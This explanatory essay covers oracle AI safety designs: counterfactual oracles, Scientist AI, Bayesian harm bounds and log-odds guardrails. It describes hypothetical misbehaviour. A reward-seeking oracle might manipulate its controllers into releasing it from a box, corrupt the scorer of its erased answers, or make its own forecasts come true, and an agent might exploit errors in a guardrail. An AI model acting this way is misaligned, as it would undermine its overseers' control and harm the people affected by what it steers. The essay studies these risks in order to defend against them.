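# Estimating the harm of an answer while treating answers as causally inert

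## What is being asked of a system that must both answer and refuse?

An oracle AI is a system that only answers questions. Safety researchers have discussed oracles for well over a decade because such a system seems easier to control than one that carries out its own plans. In some recent designs, an oracle should work out its answers as if they were causally inert, meaning that they have no effect on the events they describe. It should also withhold any answer whose release would probably cause harm.

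An invented example shows where the difficulty lies. Suppose that a bank will fail within a month with probability 0.10 if nobody publishes a forecast about it. Depositors and lenders read forecasts, however, and some of them pull their money out when the news is bad. If a forecaster announces a failure probability of q, the bank fails with probability 0.05 + 0.9q. (These numbers are an illustration, as is every later number about this bank.)

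A forecaster who imagines a month without any forecast estimates the bank's probability of failure at 0.10. If she announces that figure, the probability becomes 0.05 + 0.9 × 0.10 = 0.14. Her estimate was correct for a world in which nobody heard it, but publishing it raised the probability of failure by four percentage points. A safety check designed to block any forecast that would help bring down the bank would have to take this increase into account, and the forecaster's calculation doesn't include it.

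### Predictions that change what they predict

Economists worried about this long before machine learning existed. *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) traces the worry to Oskar Morgenstern, who argued in 1928 that any economic forecast published with authority and reach would change economic activity, and so change the outcome it predicted. He concluded that statistics and economic theory alone could not make economic forecasting possible.

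A prediction whose release changes the probability of the thing predicted is now called a performative prediction. Some are self-fulfilling. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner give the example of a video platform that predicts a visitor will like a video, displays it prominently for that reason, and so makes a click more likely. Others are self-negating, as when a traffic service predicts an empty road and so sends drivers onto it. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey of the field, covers both kinds.

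In 1954, Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani distinguished private predictions, which have no causal power, from public ones, which can alter the course of events. The bank forecast is harmless while it stays in the forecaster's notebook. For an AI system, the same distinction applies between what the system computes internally and the released answer, which is the output that reaches readers.

### Oracles and the Scientist AI

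An oracle does not escape the problem, because its readers can withdraw a deposit or place a trade even though it cannot. *Robust Computer Algebra, Theorem Proving, and Oracle AI* (2017) describes the user as an oracle's only route to influencing the world, but that influence can be extensive. In *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017) start from an oracle in a perfect "box", with a single output channel and no other contact with the world, and point out that it still affects the world through its answers. They deliberately assume the worst case, in which the oracle is arbitrarily intelligent, seeks reward, and has at least one possible output that would lead its human controllers to release it, so it picks that output.

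One response is to build an oracle that has nothing to gain from any particular outcome. This is the idea behind Scientist AI, which Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, proposed as an alternative to AI agents, systems that plan and act in pursuit of goals. The proposed system has two parts:

- A world model takes a body of observations and generates theories about what caused them. It weights the theories by their posterior probability, the probability that follows by Bayes' rule from a set of starting assumptions (the prior) and the data.
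- An inference machine takes a question together with a candidate answer, and uses the weighted theories to estimate the probability that the answer is true.

In the bank example, the question would include the bank's accounts and the state of the market, the candidate answer would be "the bank fails within a month", and the output would be a number such as 0.10. There are too many theories to calculate this number exactly, so a neural network would approximate it. The approximation is expected to improve as the network gets more computing power.

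Bengio and colleagues argue that agency is dangerous only when it combines intelligence, the means to act on the world, and goal-directedness. Their design keeps the intelligence but limits the system's actions to reporting probabilities. They aim to avoid giving it goals by training it to explain a fixed set of data, with no reward for anything that happens in the world afterwards. The system also keeps no memory between queries, so two identical queries get the same answer.

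Human writing is full of people pursuing goals, so the data also need care. The design separates "someone wrote that the bank is sound" from "the bank is sound". It treats the first as an observation and the second as one hypothesis that might explain it, alongside others, such as that the writer owns shares in the bank. The authors hope that a system trained to explain such statements will be less likely to imitate the people who made them. They grant that agency might still emerge in unexpected ways and call for more research on it.

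The 2025 paper is a research plan and contains no equations. A more formal sequel, *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026), divides the system slightly differently, into a predictor and a scaffold. The predictor is the trained model that supplies probabilities. The scaffold is the ordinary code around it that releases or withholds outputs.

### Why designers want the system to ignore its own effects

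The case for ignoring effects is clearest when we train a forecaster the obvious way. Suppose a machine announces a probability q that the bank will fail, and a month later it receives a penalty equal to the squared difference between q and the result, with failure counted as 1 and survival as 0. This is a standard way to reward accurate probabilities. With the bank's numbers, the expected penalty is 0.05 + 0.8q(1 − q).

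Under that formula, announcing a 0.10 probability of failure incurs an average penalty of 0.122. Announcing 0 incurs a penalty of only 0.05, because a reassured public leaves its money where it is and the bank then fails just 5 percent of the time. Announcing 1 also incurs a penalty of 0.05, because the resulting panic brings the bank down 95 percent of the time. The two best strategies are therefore to predict certain safety or certain ruin, and they score equally well. Because the formula rewards making the outcome predictable, a system can score well by causing the bank to fail, even if it has no aim of harming the bank.

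A model can score well by fitting the world as it stands, which Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call learning, or by pushing the world towards a state that is easier to predict, which they call steering. A designer who wants only learning has to remove the reward for steering.

Even a system that never steers in order to score better faces a further problem. Some questions have several self-fulfilling answers, each of which would be correct if announced, so accuracy does not settle which one to give. *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles Via Lattice Theory* (2026) treats any rule for picking one of them as discretion that a capable system could in principle bend towards outcomes it favours. Bengio and colleagues have the same concern in their 2025 proposal, which is why they want to restrict the questions in addition to training on fixed data.

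Their remedy is to ask the question on the assumption that the answer has no influence, for instance because somebody deletes it at once. This can be called a self-excluding query. For the bank, it has one answer, 0.10, calculated without considering any announcement. The idea goes back to Armstrong and O'Rourke's "counterfactual oracle", which answers as if nobody will ever read the answer.

### Why designers also want it to refuse

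None of this makes the answer safe to publish. The forecast is made as if nobody will read it, but the bank's depositors will respond to it if they do.

A more accurate public forecast would not help either. In the bank example, only a forecast of 0.50 is still correct after people react to it, since 0.05 + 0.9 × 0.50 = 0.50. A forecaster who insisted on a correct public forecast would have to announce 0.50, which would multiply the risk of failure by five. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (Perdomo, 2025) proves a related general result. Social events can always be predicted accurately and efficiently, however the predictions influence the data, but the predictions that achieve this are often undesirable. People who ask for a risk assessment usually hope the forecast will not come true. As *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) observes, a question about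 future risks should ideally produce self-negating prophecies, warnings that lead someone to prevent the predicted harm.

Many harmful answers are not performative in this narrow sense. A correct recipe for a biological weapon is correct whether or not anyone reads it, but it does harm only if someone does. Bengio and colleagues list weapon design and propaganda tailored to sway elections among the ways a user might misuse a Scientist AI. They add that a user could build an agent out of a system not meant to be one by repeatedly asking it what an agent would do next to reach some goal and carrying out each step.

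The designers address all of these with a guardrail, a check that withholds an output when its estimated harm passes a threshold. In the 2025 proposal, a second instance of the Scientist AI estimates whether revealing the first instance's answer would cause harm, without altering the answer. The same kind of check could screen the actions of other AI systems. When the guardrail blocks a forecast, the system abstains, meaning it releases no prediction for that query.

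When a system refuses to answer, people who would have used the answer well lose it too. In general, a system cannot avoid this loss by wording every answer so that it helps only the well-meaning. *Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety* (Mattsson, Berker and colleagues, 2026) models the question as a contest between a defender and an attacker who both see the AI's advice, and in which one side's gain is the other's loss. If the attacker can solve every problem the defender can, and can also solve systems of linear equations, then advice that always lets the defender find her best strategy also always lets the attacker find his. Silence avoids this problem but gives the defender no help. The model is stylised and does not cover forecasts that change their own targets, but it suggests that better wording will not make refusal unnecessary.

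### Setting an answer and learning from one

The phrase "the probability that the bank fails, given a forecast of 0.50" doesn't settle what the guardrail should estimate, because it has two meanings that can give very different probabilities.

Suppose the forecaster has seen the bank's books and announces 0.50 only when she has found a shortfall in them. Someone who hears the announcement learns that other people will hear it and may panic, and that there is probably a shortfall. Both raise the probability that the bank will fail. Taking both into account is called conditioning, which means treating the answer as evidence, including evidence about whatever produced it.

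Suppose that a prankster who knows nothing about the bank breaks into the forecaster's website and posts 0.50. Depositors panic just as before, but the bank's books are no worse than they were yesterday. This is an intervention, written do(q), in which someone sets the released answer to q from outside. The bank formula describes interventions, so do(0.50) gives a failure probability of 0.50. Conditioning on the honest forecaster's 0.50 would give a higher probability, because the hole in the books also makes failure more likely.

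The guardrail needs to estimate harm by intervening on the answer rather than conditioning on it. Deaths are more common on days with a hurricane warning than on days without one, so a guardrail that only conditioned on the warning might class it as dangerous and suppress it. Intervening means changing only the warning while holding the weather fixed, which shows that the warning saves lives.

*Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions* (2022) points out that deploying a predictive model is itself a causal intervention. Bengio and colleagues build this into their 2026 design. Conditioning on the training data changes only the predictor's estimates, whereas releasing an answer is an action in the world. They therefore require the predictor to handle questions that contain a do() term, which may change only its estimates of the future. For example, a forced announcement may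 change the estimated chance that the bank fails next week, but it must not change the estimate of what was in the books last week.

### Log-odds

The guardrail also needs a scale for measuring the difference an answer makes, and Bengio and colleagues use log-odds. The odds of an event are the probability that it happens divided by the probability that it does not, and the log-odds are the natural logarithm of that ratio.

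The harm event H, which the designers want the guardrail to prevent, is the failure of the bank. With no forecast, the probability of H is 0.10, so the odds are 0.10/0.90, or 1 to 9, and the log-odds are about −2.20. If the forecaster announces 0.10, the probability rises to 0.14, so the odds are 0.14/0.86 and the log-odds are about −1.82. The announcement therefore raises the log-odds of H by about 0.38.

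Log-odds are less familiar than percentage points, but they make it easier to see changes in small risks that barely show in percentage points. An answer that raised the chance of a catastrophe from 0.001 to 0.01 would add less than one percentage point, but about 2.31 in log-odds. That is six times the log-odds increase from the bank forecast, which added four percentage points. This emphasis seems right for a check meant to catch rare disasters. The guardrail in the 2026 design compares the log-odds of H if the system releases the answer with the log-odds if it abstains, and blocks the answer when the increase is too large.

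The design proposed by Bengio and colleagues appears contradictory, though they maintain that it is not. The system must assume that an answer will have no effect on the world while producing it, then predict the answer's effect to decide whether to release it.

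## How can a system answer as if nobody will read the answer?

The most direct way to make a system answer as if nobody will read its answer is to ensure that sometimes nobody reads it. Armstrong and O'Rourke built their counterfactual oracle on this idea.

They start from a design that is safe but useless. Suppose that the operators switch the oracle off after every question, before anyone looks at its answer. The oracle then has nothing to gain from influencing its readers, but it has nothing to gain from being right either, because nobody ever checks. The counterfactual oracle brings back the checking, but only for answers that stay hidden. It works as follows:

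1. A user asks about some measurable quantity F, such as a company's share price in three months, and the oracle produces an answer, o.
2. A random draw decides whether to hide the answer. This happens with some small probability, and Armstrong and O'Rourke call it an erasure.
3. If there is no erasure, the operators shut the oracle down immediately with a reward of zero. Only afterwards do they read the answer.
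4. If there is an erasure, nobody ever reads the answer. An automated system stores it, waits for the true value of F to arrive from a source chosen in advance, and rewards the oracle according to how close it came.

The oracle must not be able to predict the draw. If it could predict that people would read a particular answer, its expected reward would be zero whatever it wrote, so it would have no incentive to make that answer accurate.

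### Why steering stops paying

Armstrong and O'Rourke write the reward as R = I × S(F, o). Here I equals 1 if there is an erasure and 0 otherwise. S is a proper scoring rule, which means a score whose average is highest when the oracle reports the value it actually expects. The most familiar choice is squared error. Written as a loss to minimise rather than a reward to maximise, it gives

L = I × (F − o)²

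Suppose erasures happen with probability p, and that in erased episodes F has mean m and variance v. The expected loss is then p × (v + (m − o)²), which is smallest when the announcement o equals m. The oracle cannot lower the loss further by changing m or v, because nobody reads o in an erased episode. With ordinary scoring, the announcement can change both, so the oracle can lower its expected loss by steering F.

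In the bank example, predicting certain safety and predicting certain ruin were joint best under ordinary scoring, and both beat an answer of 0.10. In an erased episode, the bank fails 10 percent of the time whatever the oracle writes. An answer of 0.10 now has an average penalty of 0.09, compared with 0.10 for an answer of 0 and 0.90 for an answer of 1, which is now the worst answer.

The same reasoning applies to answers designed to persuade people to release the oracle from its box. By the time anyone reads such an answer, the episode is over and the reward is zero. The answers can also be long, whereas the low-bandwidth oracle, the other design in the same paper, can only choose answers from a limited list. Users can ask the oracle several questions at once, and the automated system adds up the scores if an erasure occurs.

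The draw needs to be random. If the operators hid forecasts only in quiet months, the oracle would learn how often banks fail in quiet months. A random draw is independent of the state of the bank, so an erasure is no evidence about what is in the books. Conditioning on an erasure therefore gives the same probability as intervening to hide the answer.

### An experiment with 26 companies

Armstrong and O'Rourke illustrated the design by training an oracle to predict the profits of 26 fictional companies. If nobody sees the forecast, company number i makes a profit of 26 − i, so the first company makes 25 and the last makes nothing. If the forecast is public, investors and consumers react to it, and the company's profit becomes 70 percent of what it would otherwise have been plus 60 percent of the forecast. For example, a company that would have made 6 if nobody saw the forecast makes 7.8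 if the oracle publicly predicts 6.

The oracle was a basic neural network with a single hidden layer of 128 units. Given a company's identity, it predicted a profit. It learned only from erased episodes, and its errors were plotted against the number of those episodes.

The mean squared error fell to zero when nobody saw the forecast but not when the forecast was public, as expected from the design. A fully trained oracle announces 6 for the company above, which then makes 7.8, and every other public forecast (except the forecast of zero) is too low in the same proportion. If each company comes up equally often, the mean squared error for public forecasts should level off at about 19, however long the training lasts.

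An oracle rewarded for accurate public forecasts could reduce that second error to zero. For the same company, it would learn to announce 10.5, which would come true because 70 percent of 6 plus 60 percent of 10.5 is 10.5. The company would make 75 percent more than if the oracle had stayed silent. The counterfactual oracle lacks this accuracy, but it has no reason to choose a forecast for its effect on the company. Its forecasts still have an effect, since announcing 6 added 1.8 to the company's profit.

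The experiment confirms that this kind of training finds the unread value. It is weak evidence about safety because a network this small could not manipulate anybody, and because Armstrong and O'Rourke did not train a second oracle on public forecasts for comparison.

### Two copies of the world

Random erasure is not always necessary. Everitt, Kumar and colleagues (2019), in *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams*, point out that ordinary supervised learning can have a similar result. If a system learns from labelled examples that its own answers could not have affected, it goes on answering as if they have no effect, even after people start to act on them. This can fail if people have already read the system's answers when the labels are produced. Their example is a system that keeps learning from share prices after traders have seen its predictions. If traders trust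 the system enough and it predicts that a share will be worth nothing in a week, the company may quickly go bankrupt, and the system then gets its full reward.

Everitt and colleagues analyse such cases with causal influence diagrams, which show what a system decides, what it is rewarded for, and what causes what. In the diagram for the share-price system, one arrow runs from the prediction to the state of the world, and another from there to the reward. The system can therefore get more reward by changing the world.

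A twin network can represent the counterfactual oracle as a diagram containing two copies of the world with the same background conditions. People read the answer and react to it in the actual copy, but nobody reads it in the counterfactual copy. The reward depends on how well the answer matches the counterfactual copy, so no chain of arrows leads from the answer through the actual world to the reward. This removes the incentive to make self-fulfilling predictions.

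The diagram makes the logic easy to see, but somebody still has to find out what happened in the counterfactual copy, and nobody can observe the same month both with and without a public forecast about the bank. Random erasure gets around this by sampling. In a few randomly chosen months, the forecast is erased before anyone reads it, and those months are used to estimate what would have happened in the others without a public forecast.

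Everitt and colleagues also acknowledge that diagrams of this kind describe the incentives of a rational agent. The diagrams do not prominently show other dangers, such as adversarial inputs to an imperfect system.

### Erasure inside a model

*Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems*, by Koen Holtman, describes an oracle that never has to hide an answer from real people. The oracle learns a model of how the world responds to what appears on its screen from past observations, and uses it to build an imaginary "planning world" in which people always see a blank screen. It works out which answer would best predict events there, then displays that answer on the real screen.

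This avoids erasing real answers, but it makes learning harder. The system must predict how people behave in front of a blank screen, and if it has always displayed an answer, its records contain no examples of that. Holtman interprets the random erasures in the original design as a kind of exploration that supplies the missing data.

He also suggests looking, as a substitute, at earlier occasions when people asked about something else. An answer about the wheat harvest, for instance, gives depositors as little information about the bank as a blank screen would. This seems reasonable for one-off questions, but less convincing if the public has come to expect a monthly forecast about the bank. Depositors might then take a blank screen as bad news, whereas people who asked about wheat and got an answer about wheat would not notice anything missing.

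### What has to happen when an answer is erased

Armstrong and O'Rourke stress that the answers people read are only as good as the scoring of the unread ones. This restricts what users can ask, because an automated system must be able to score each answer. The question has to be precise, and there has to be a real result to check the answer against. In their example, users ask whether a medical treatment will work. The oracle's answer is useful only if, whenever an erasure occurs, somebody tests the treatment and the result reaches the scoring system.

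For the bank this is easy, because it will fail or survive the month anyway. It is much harder for a proposal that nobody would try without a favourable forecast. After an erasure, the operators would have to try it without knowing what the oracle predicted. If the proposal is dangerous, trying it could cause the harm they consulted the oracle to avoid.

The argument for safety assumes that the oracle cannot manipulate the automated scoring system. If it could write an answer that corrupted the scorer, it would have a strong incentive to do so, because it is rewarded only in erased episodes. The erased answers also have to stay hidden until the outcome is known. If an engineer reads the log of erased forecasts and sells her shares in the bank, the forecast has affected the bank.

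Each erasure also deprives the user of a forecast, which might have been an important warning, so designers have a reason to keep erasures rare. But the oracle learns only from erasures. If they occur once in a hundred questions, it needs about 100,000 questions to collect a thousand scores.

### When there is another oracle

Armstrong and O'Rourke warn against putting the same question to a second oracle when the first oracle's answer has been erased. The erasure hides only the first oracle's answer. If the first oracle can predict that people will turn to the second, its best answer is a prediction for a world in which they read the second oracle's forecast, whereas the user wanted to know what would happen without the influence of either.

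Two oracles can undermine each other even if nobody deliberately asks twice. Suppose two firms each run a counterfactual oracle on the bank. Each firm erases one forecast in a hundred, using its own random draw, and depositors who cannot find one firm's forecast rely on the other's. Nearly every time the first oracle earns a reward, the second oracle's forecast is public. If the second announces r, the first therefore does best by answering roughly 0.05 + 0.9r, and the same rule applies to the second when the first announces a forecast.

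With these numbers, both oracles eventually announce about 0.46, even though the bank would fail only 10 percent of the time if neither firm published anything. Each oracle gains nothing from the influence of its own forecast but learns to predict the influence of the other's, so both forecasts end up close to the self-fulfilling value of 0.50.

The firms could fix this by sharing a single random draw, so that both forecasts disappeared in the same months. Both oracles would then answer 0.10. But this requires the firms to cooperate, and they may be competitors or not know about each other.

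The difficulty remains when the erasure is moved into a model. Holtman notes that if people in the planning world routinely consult a second oracle when they see a blank screen, the first oracle's answers become harder to interpret and use. A designer could try to blank the second oracle in the planning world too, but would first have to know that it exists and find it in the model.

### The wrong world

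Jobst Heitzig argues in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles Via Lattice Theory* that even if all of this works, what would happen if nobody read the answer is the wrong thing for the oracle to report. Someone who asks a question already knows that she will read the reply, so she cannot truthfully assume that she never learns it. If the outcome depends on what she comes to believe, the answer describes a situation she is not in.

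Announcing the unread answer of 0.10 raises the bank's probability of failure to 0.14. A depositor deciding whether to move her savings would then be relying on a figure that became wrong when it was published. Correcting the figure to 0.14 doesn't help, because announcing that would raise the probability to about 0.18.

Heitzig is right about this, but the gap was already visible in the experiment with the 26 companies, where the error on public forecasts never reached zero. Armstrong and O'Rourke say that their oracle predicts what profits would be in an erasure, and that actual profits will differ most of the time. The size of the gap depends on the question. It is zero for the date of the next solar eclipse, but can be very large for a forecast about a bank that depends on public confidence.

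Heitzig attributes the advice to ask only counterfactual questions to two earlier works. He describes the simplest version as asking how likely an event is, assuming the answer gets deleted or has no effect. Neither work's main text recommends that version.

In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) address the different problem of how a guardrail could put an upper bound on the probability that an action causes harm when many theories fit the data and nobody knows which is true. They derive such bounds, test them in a simulation and list the problems that remain. The main text does not advise asking only counterfactual questions.

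Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues (2026) do give such advice in *The Scientist AI*, a non-technical overview. They propose asking only counterfactual questions during training, but these concern answers that the system does give. The system has to estimate "the probability of event Y if you were to output q" for various values of q. For the bank, the correct estimates would be 0.05 if the system outputs 0, 0.14 if it outputs 0.10, and 0.95 if it outputs 1.

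The "wrong world" objection does not apply to these questions. If the system announces 0.10, then the question about an output of 0.10 was about the world its readers are in. But Fornasiere and colleagues say that ensuring accurate answers to these questions remains an open problem, and somebody still has to decide which value of q to announce. The objection does apply to the version in the 2025 Scientist AI proposal, where someone deletes the answer, and to the counterfactual oracle.

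### What an unread forecast is good for

The best reply to Heitzig is that the unread value can be useful even though it poorly predicts what will happen once people have read it. A doctor may tell a patient how an illness usually develops without treatment. The patient plans to accept treatment, so she doesn't expect that outcome, but she needs the information to judge what the treatment is worth. A regulator who reads 0.10 learns how fragile the bank is before any announcement, which helps her decide whether to step in. The number is useful to her only if she knows that it excludes the effect of people reading it. A depositor who mistakes it for the risk after publication will underestimate her risk.

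Heitzig keeps the probability that the event would have if nobody read the answer. He proposes reporting a set of probabilities rather than a single one, and each set that meets his conditions must include a "no-information baseline", the probability of the event if the oracle in effect declines to answer.

A guardrail also needs this baseline, since it compares the risk after a release (0.14 for the bank) with the risk if the system abstains (0.10). An oracle that answers as if nobody will read its answer can supply the 0.10, but getting the 0.14 requires a different question about what happens when people read the answer.

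## How does a guardrail estimate the harm an answer would cause?

To estimate the harm from an answer, a guardrail has to predict what people will do with it. Several theories about those people may fit the evidence but imply different levels of danger. Bengio and colleagues derive harm bounds for this situation in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* The bounds cover actions in general, including releasing an answer.

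Suppose a user asks which gate of a large dam would fail first in a flood. The harm event H is that somebody sabotages the dam within a year. The guardrail has three theories about what would happen if the system answered. (All the numbers for the dam are invented.)

| Theory | Posterior probability | Probability of H if the system answers | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anyone who might attack already knows the answer | 0.90 | 0.001 | 0.0009 |
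| The answer would give some people the idea | 0.09 | 0.02 | 0.0018 |
| An attacker is ready and lacks only this detail | 0.01 | 0.30 | 0.0030 |

Releasing the answer and watching what happens would help show which theory is true, but it could also cause the sabotage, so the guardrail has to decide with the evidence it already has.

### A committee of theories

Bengio and colleagues compare the theories to a committee of wise people. One member has the correct theory, but nobody knows who. Weighting each member's vote by the posterior probability of their theory gives a risk estimate of 0.0057, the sum of the last column. This is a sensible best guess, but it is far too low if the correct member is in a pessimistic minority. If an attacker really is waiting, the true risk is more than fifty times higher.

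The committee could instead always defer to its most pessimistic member. It would then never underestimate the risk, but a single crank could block every answer. The compromise is to defer to the most pessimistic member whose theory is still plausible. Under conditions described below, this gives an upper limit on the true risk:

P(H | x, D, τ*) ≤ the largest value of P(H | x, D, τ) for any theory τ in S

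The symbols have the following meanings:

- H is the harm event.
- x is the situation together with the proposed action, which here is releasing the answer.
- D is everything the system has observed so far.
- τ is a theory, and τ* is the true theory.
- S is the set of theories that are still plausible given D.

To build S, we rank the theories from most to least probable and choose a cut-off, k. (The paper's symbol for the cut-off is α, which the 2026 design uses for something else.) A theory belongs in S if its posterior is at least k times the total posterior of that theory and every theory ranked above it.

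The upper limit on the risk depends heavily on k. If k is 0.05, the waiting-attacker theory is excluded, because 0.01 is less than 5 percent of the total, and the limit is 0.02. If k is 0.005, the theory is included, and the limit is 0.30.

### Two versions of the guarantee

The simpler version of the result assumes that the observations are independent and all come from the same distribution (i.i.d.). In that case, the posterior of the true theory approaches 1 as data accumulate, and the guardrail doesn't need a cut-off. It can pick the theory with the largest product of posterior and harm probability, and use that theory's harm probability as the limit. In the dam example, that is the waiting-attacker theory, so the limit is 0.30.

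Once the true theory has the highest posterior, any other theory can have a larger product only by predicting more harm, so the limit is at least as high as the true risk. This holds only after enough observations, and the theorem does not give the number required.

The i.i.d. assumption is also unrealistic, as the authors acknowledge. It is especially doubtful for a system whose answers people read, because each answer may change their behavior and therefore what the system observes next.

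The second version drops the assumption. The true theory may then never become the most probable one, but with probability at least 1 − δ, its posterior never drops below δ times its prior. Bengio and colleagues explain this by imagining a share whose price is 1 divided by the posterior of the true theory. Nobody can expect to make money by holding this share. If it had more than a 5 percent chance of rising twentyfold, a buyer could expect a profit, so the chance is at most 5 percent.

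Suppose the true theory has a prior of 0.01. Then the chance that its posterior ever falls below 0.0005 is at most 5 percent. If the designers set k just below 0.0005, the true theory stays in S with at least 95 percent probability, however long the system runs. As long as the true theory is in S, the largest harm probability in S is at least as high as the true harm probability.

In general, k has to be smaller than δ times the prior of the true theory. Designers don't know which theory is true, so they don't know its prior and can only guess how small k needs to be.

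The paper also gives a weaker bound that does not require S. This bound is the largest product in the table divided by δ times the prior of the true theory. With the same δ and prior, the dam's limit would be 0.0030/0.0005 = 6, which is useless because no probability exceeds 1.

### The exploding slot machine

Bengio and colleagues tested these ideas in a simulated game with a slot machine that can explode. The machine has ten arms, and each arm has ten features that are either switched on or off. A hidden list determines which features earn a reward. There are 1,024 possible lists, all equally likely at the start. Pulling an arm gives one unit of reward for each feature that is switched on and appears in the list, plus or minus some random noise.

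The agent learns from each payout and tends to choose arms it expects to pay well. If a single payout exceeds a fixed limit, the machine explodes and the episode ends. Otherwise, the episode lasts for up to 25 pulls. The best-paying arms are deliberately the most dangerous, to imitate situations where profit conflicts with safety.

They compared four guardrails over 10,000 episodes. Each blocks an arm if its estimated chance of an explosion exceeds a threshold, C, but they estimate that chance differently:

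- The "cheating" guardrail knows the true list.
- The averaging guardrail weights all the lists by their posterior probability.
- The i.i.d. guardrail uses the list with the largest product of posterior and harm probability, even though the data in this game are not i.i.d.
- The cut-off guardrail uses the most pessimistic list in S.

The averaging guardrail prevented every explosion when its threshold was low. At higher thresholds, it allowed many and generally earned less reward than the cheating guardrail. When k was close to 1, the cut-off guardrail blocked little and the machine often exploded. When k was close to 0, it blocked almost everything, so there were few explosions but also little reward. At intermediate values of k, it performed much like the averaging guardrail, sometimes better and sometimes worse. The i.i.d. guardrail was about as cautious as the cut-off guardrail with k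 close to 0.

Even the cheating guardrail allowed many explosions when C was 0.1. A 10 percent risk on each of 25 pulls gives a 93 percent chance of at least one explosion, so knowing the truth does not help much if the threshold for a single action is too high.

Each list in the experiment has a prior of 1/1,024, so a formal 95 percent guarantee requires k to be below about 0.00005, which is in the range where the guardrail blocks almost everything. With larger values of k, the guardrail overestimated the risk much more often than the theory guarantees, but mostly for the safer arms. When an arm had a true explosion risk of 0.5 and k was large, the guardrail usually underestimated that risk.

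### The true theory has to be on the committee

All of these bounds assume that the true theory has a prior above zero. This is true by construction in the slot machine game. It is much harder to justify for a system that answers questions about the real world, because one of the system's theories would have to describe correctly how people respond to its answers.

Suppose an attacker is waiting, but none of the guardrail's theories include one. The most pessimistic plausible theory gives a risk of 0.02, while the true risk is 0.30. Lowering k doesn't help, because there is no better theory to let in.

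This is a general problem for Bayesian methods, called non-realizability. *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment*, part of a series on an alternative called infra-Bayesianism, begins from the fact that classical Bayesian learning agents assume one of their hypotheses describes the true environment.

*A Safety Guarantee and Its Boundary* objects that, to know the harm bound applies, designers would have to check that the system's theories include one that is right about everything relevant to harm. If they could check that, they would already have most of the safety assurance the bound was meant to provide. The source is weak, since LessWrong's automated filter rejected the post under a rule against text written with language models. But the original paper plainly states the condition the objection relies on, and I think the objection is sound as far as it goes.

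Bengio and colleagues point out that if the true theory is missing and the data are i.i.d., the posterior concentrates on whichever theories come closest to the truth, so the post overstates its case when it claims that nothing survives. But this does little to help a guardrail, because a theory can predict ordinary events well and still be wrong about a rare attack. The posterior may also never settle on one theory. In one of their examples, the coin is fair, but the system considers only two theories, one in which the coin favours heads and one in which it favours tails by the same amount. As the tosses continue, the system swings forever between being nearly certain of one theory and nearly certain of the other.

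In *Bounding the probability of harm from an AI to create a guardrail*, Bengio describes the requirement as a "sufficiently broad prior". He finds the approach promising because the network's estimates should improve with computing power, so a more powerful system could have a more reliable guardrail.

The paper lists several other open problems. A simple theory that treats harmless actions as harmful can remain plausible however much data the system collects. The paper leaves open how to limit the resulting overcaution, though it suggests learning from a mentor who demonstrates safe behaviour. Complete theories of the world are also too large to compute with, and the guardrail would have to search through them for a cautious one every time it checked an action. A neural network would make errors in this search, and an agent proposing actions might learn to exploit those errors.

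### From a bound to a veto

The 2025 Scientist AI proposal turns risk estimates into a rule for blocking outputs. Bengio and colleagues describe three steps:

1. The system works out the plausible interpretations of a safety rule.
2. It estimates the probability that the output violates at least one of them.
3. If that probability is above a threshold, the guardrail rejects the output.

Suppose the rule is "do not help anyone attack infrastructure". A narrow reading forbids only instructions for an attack, and the answer about the dam has a 1 percent chance of violating it. A broader reading also forbids revealing weaknesses, and the chance of violating it is 60 percent. If the broader reading has a weight of 0.2, the weighted average is about 13 percent, but the probability of violating at least one plausible reading is at least 60 percent. The veto therefore extends the committee's caution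 about the facts to the meaning of the rule.

The guardrail can also reject questions whose assumptions are contradictory or extremely improbable. The probability of an event given something impossible is undefined, so any number would be as good as any other, and a hidden agent could choose whichever number suited it. The short-term proposal is to build guardrails from existing language models, fine-tuned to give short explanations of their risk estimates. A full Scientist AI would replace these later.

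### Measuring the difference an answer makes

A guardrail that blocks answers whenever the total probability of harm exceeds a threshold can block answers that add no risk. Suppose the threshold is 1 percent and a war has raised the risk of sabotage to 5 percent. The guardrail would then block an answer about the boiling point of water, because the risk is 5 percent whether or not the system answers.

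The 2026 design avoids this by measuring how much the answer adds to the risk. Bengio and colleagues define the excess log-odds of harm as follows:

excess = logit Q(H | c, do(release q)) − logit Q(H | c, do(abstain))

Here Q is the predictor's probability, and logit converts a probability into log-odds. The context, c, includes the background to the question and can include earlier queries. The term do(release q) sets the released answer to q, while do(abstain) sets it to "no prediction". Both interventions change only this answer, not the system's policy for other questions.

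The guardrail withholds the answer if the excess is at least α, a threshold that the designers choose. For the dam, suppose the risk of sabotage is 0.001 if the system abstains, and use the weighted average of 0.0057 if it answers:

- If the system answers, the log-odds are ln(0.0057/0.9943) ≈ −5.16.
- If it abstains, they are ln(0.001/0.999) ≈ −6.91.
- The excess is about 1.75.

With an α of 0.69, the guardrail would allow answers that raise the odds of harm by up to just under a factor of two. This answer raises them nearly sixfold, so the guardrail withholds it. With an α of 2, which corresponds to a factor of about 7.4, the guardrail would release it.

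The calculation uses the weighted average because the predictor approximates the Bayesian posterior, which averages over theories. The 2026 formula doesn't search for the most pessimistic plausible theory. If it used the waiting-attacker theory instead of the average, the excess would be about 6.06, and the guardrail would block the answer even with an α of 2. Bengio and colleagues say that α should be conservative enough to allow for errors in the estimate, but that margin doesn't provide the earlier paper's guarantee. They also say their theorems don't establish whether the posterior accounts for the relevant dangers.

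Using log-odds makes the check stricter for rare harms but laxer for common ones. With an α of 0.69, the guardrail would block an answer that raised a risk from 0.001 to 0.003 but release one that raised it from 0.20 to 0.33, even though the extra 13 percentage points could mean many more victims.

Extremely small risks are an exception. Log-odds become infinite at probabilities of 0 and 1, so the design replaces any probability below a small number ε with ε itself. If ε were one in a million, the guardrail would not detect that an answer raised a risk from one in a billion to one in ten million. The designers therefore need to set ε low enough for the guardrail to detect changes in the probability of the rarest harm they care about.

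### Judging the text or judging its release

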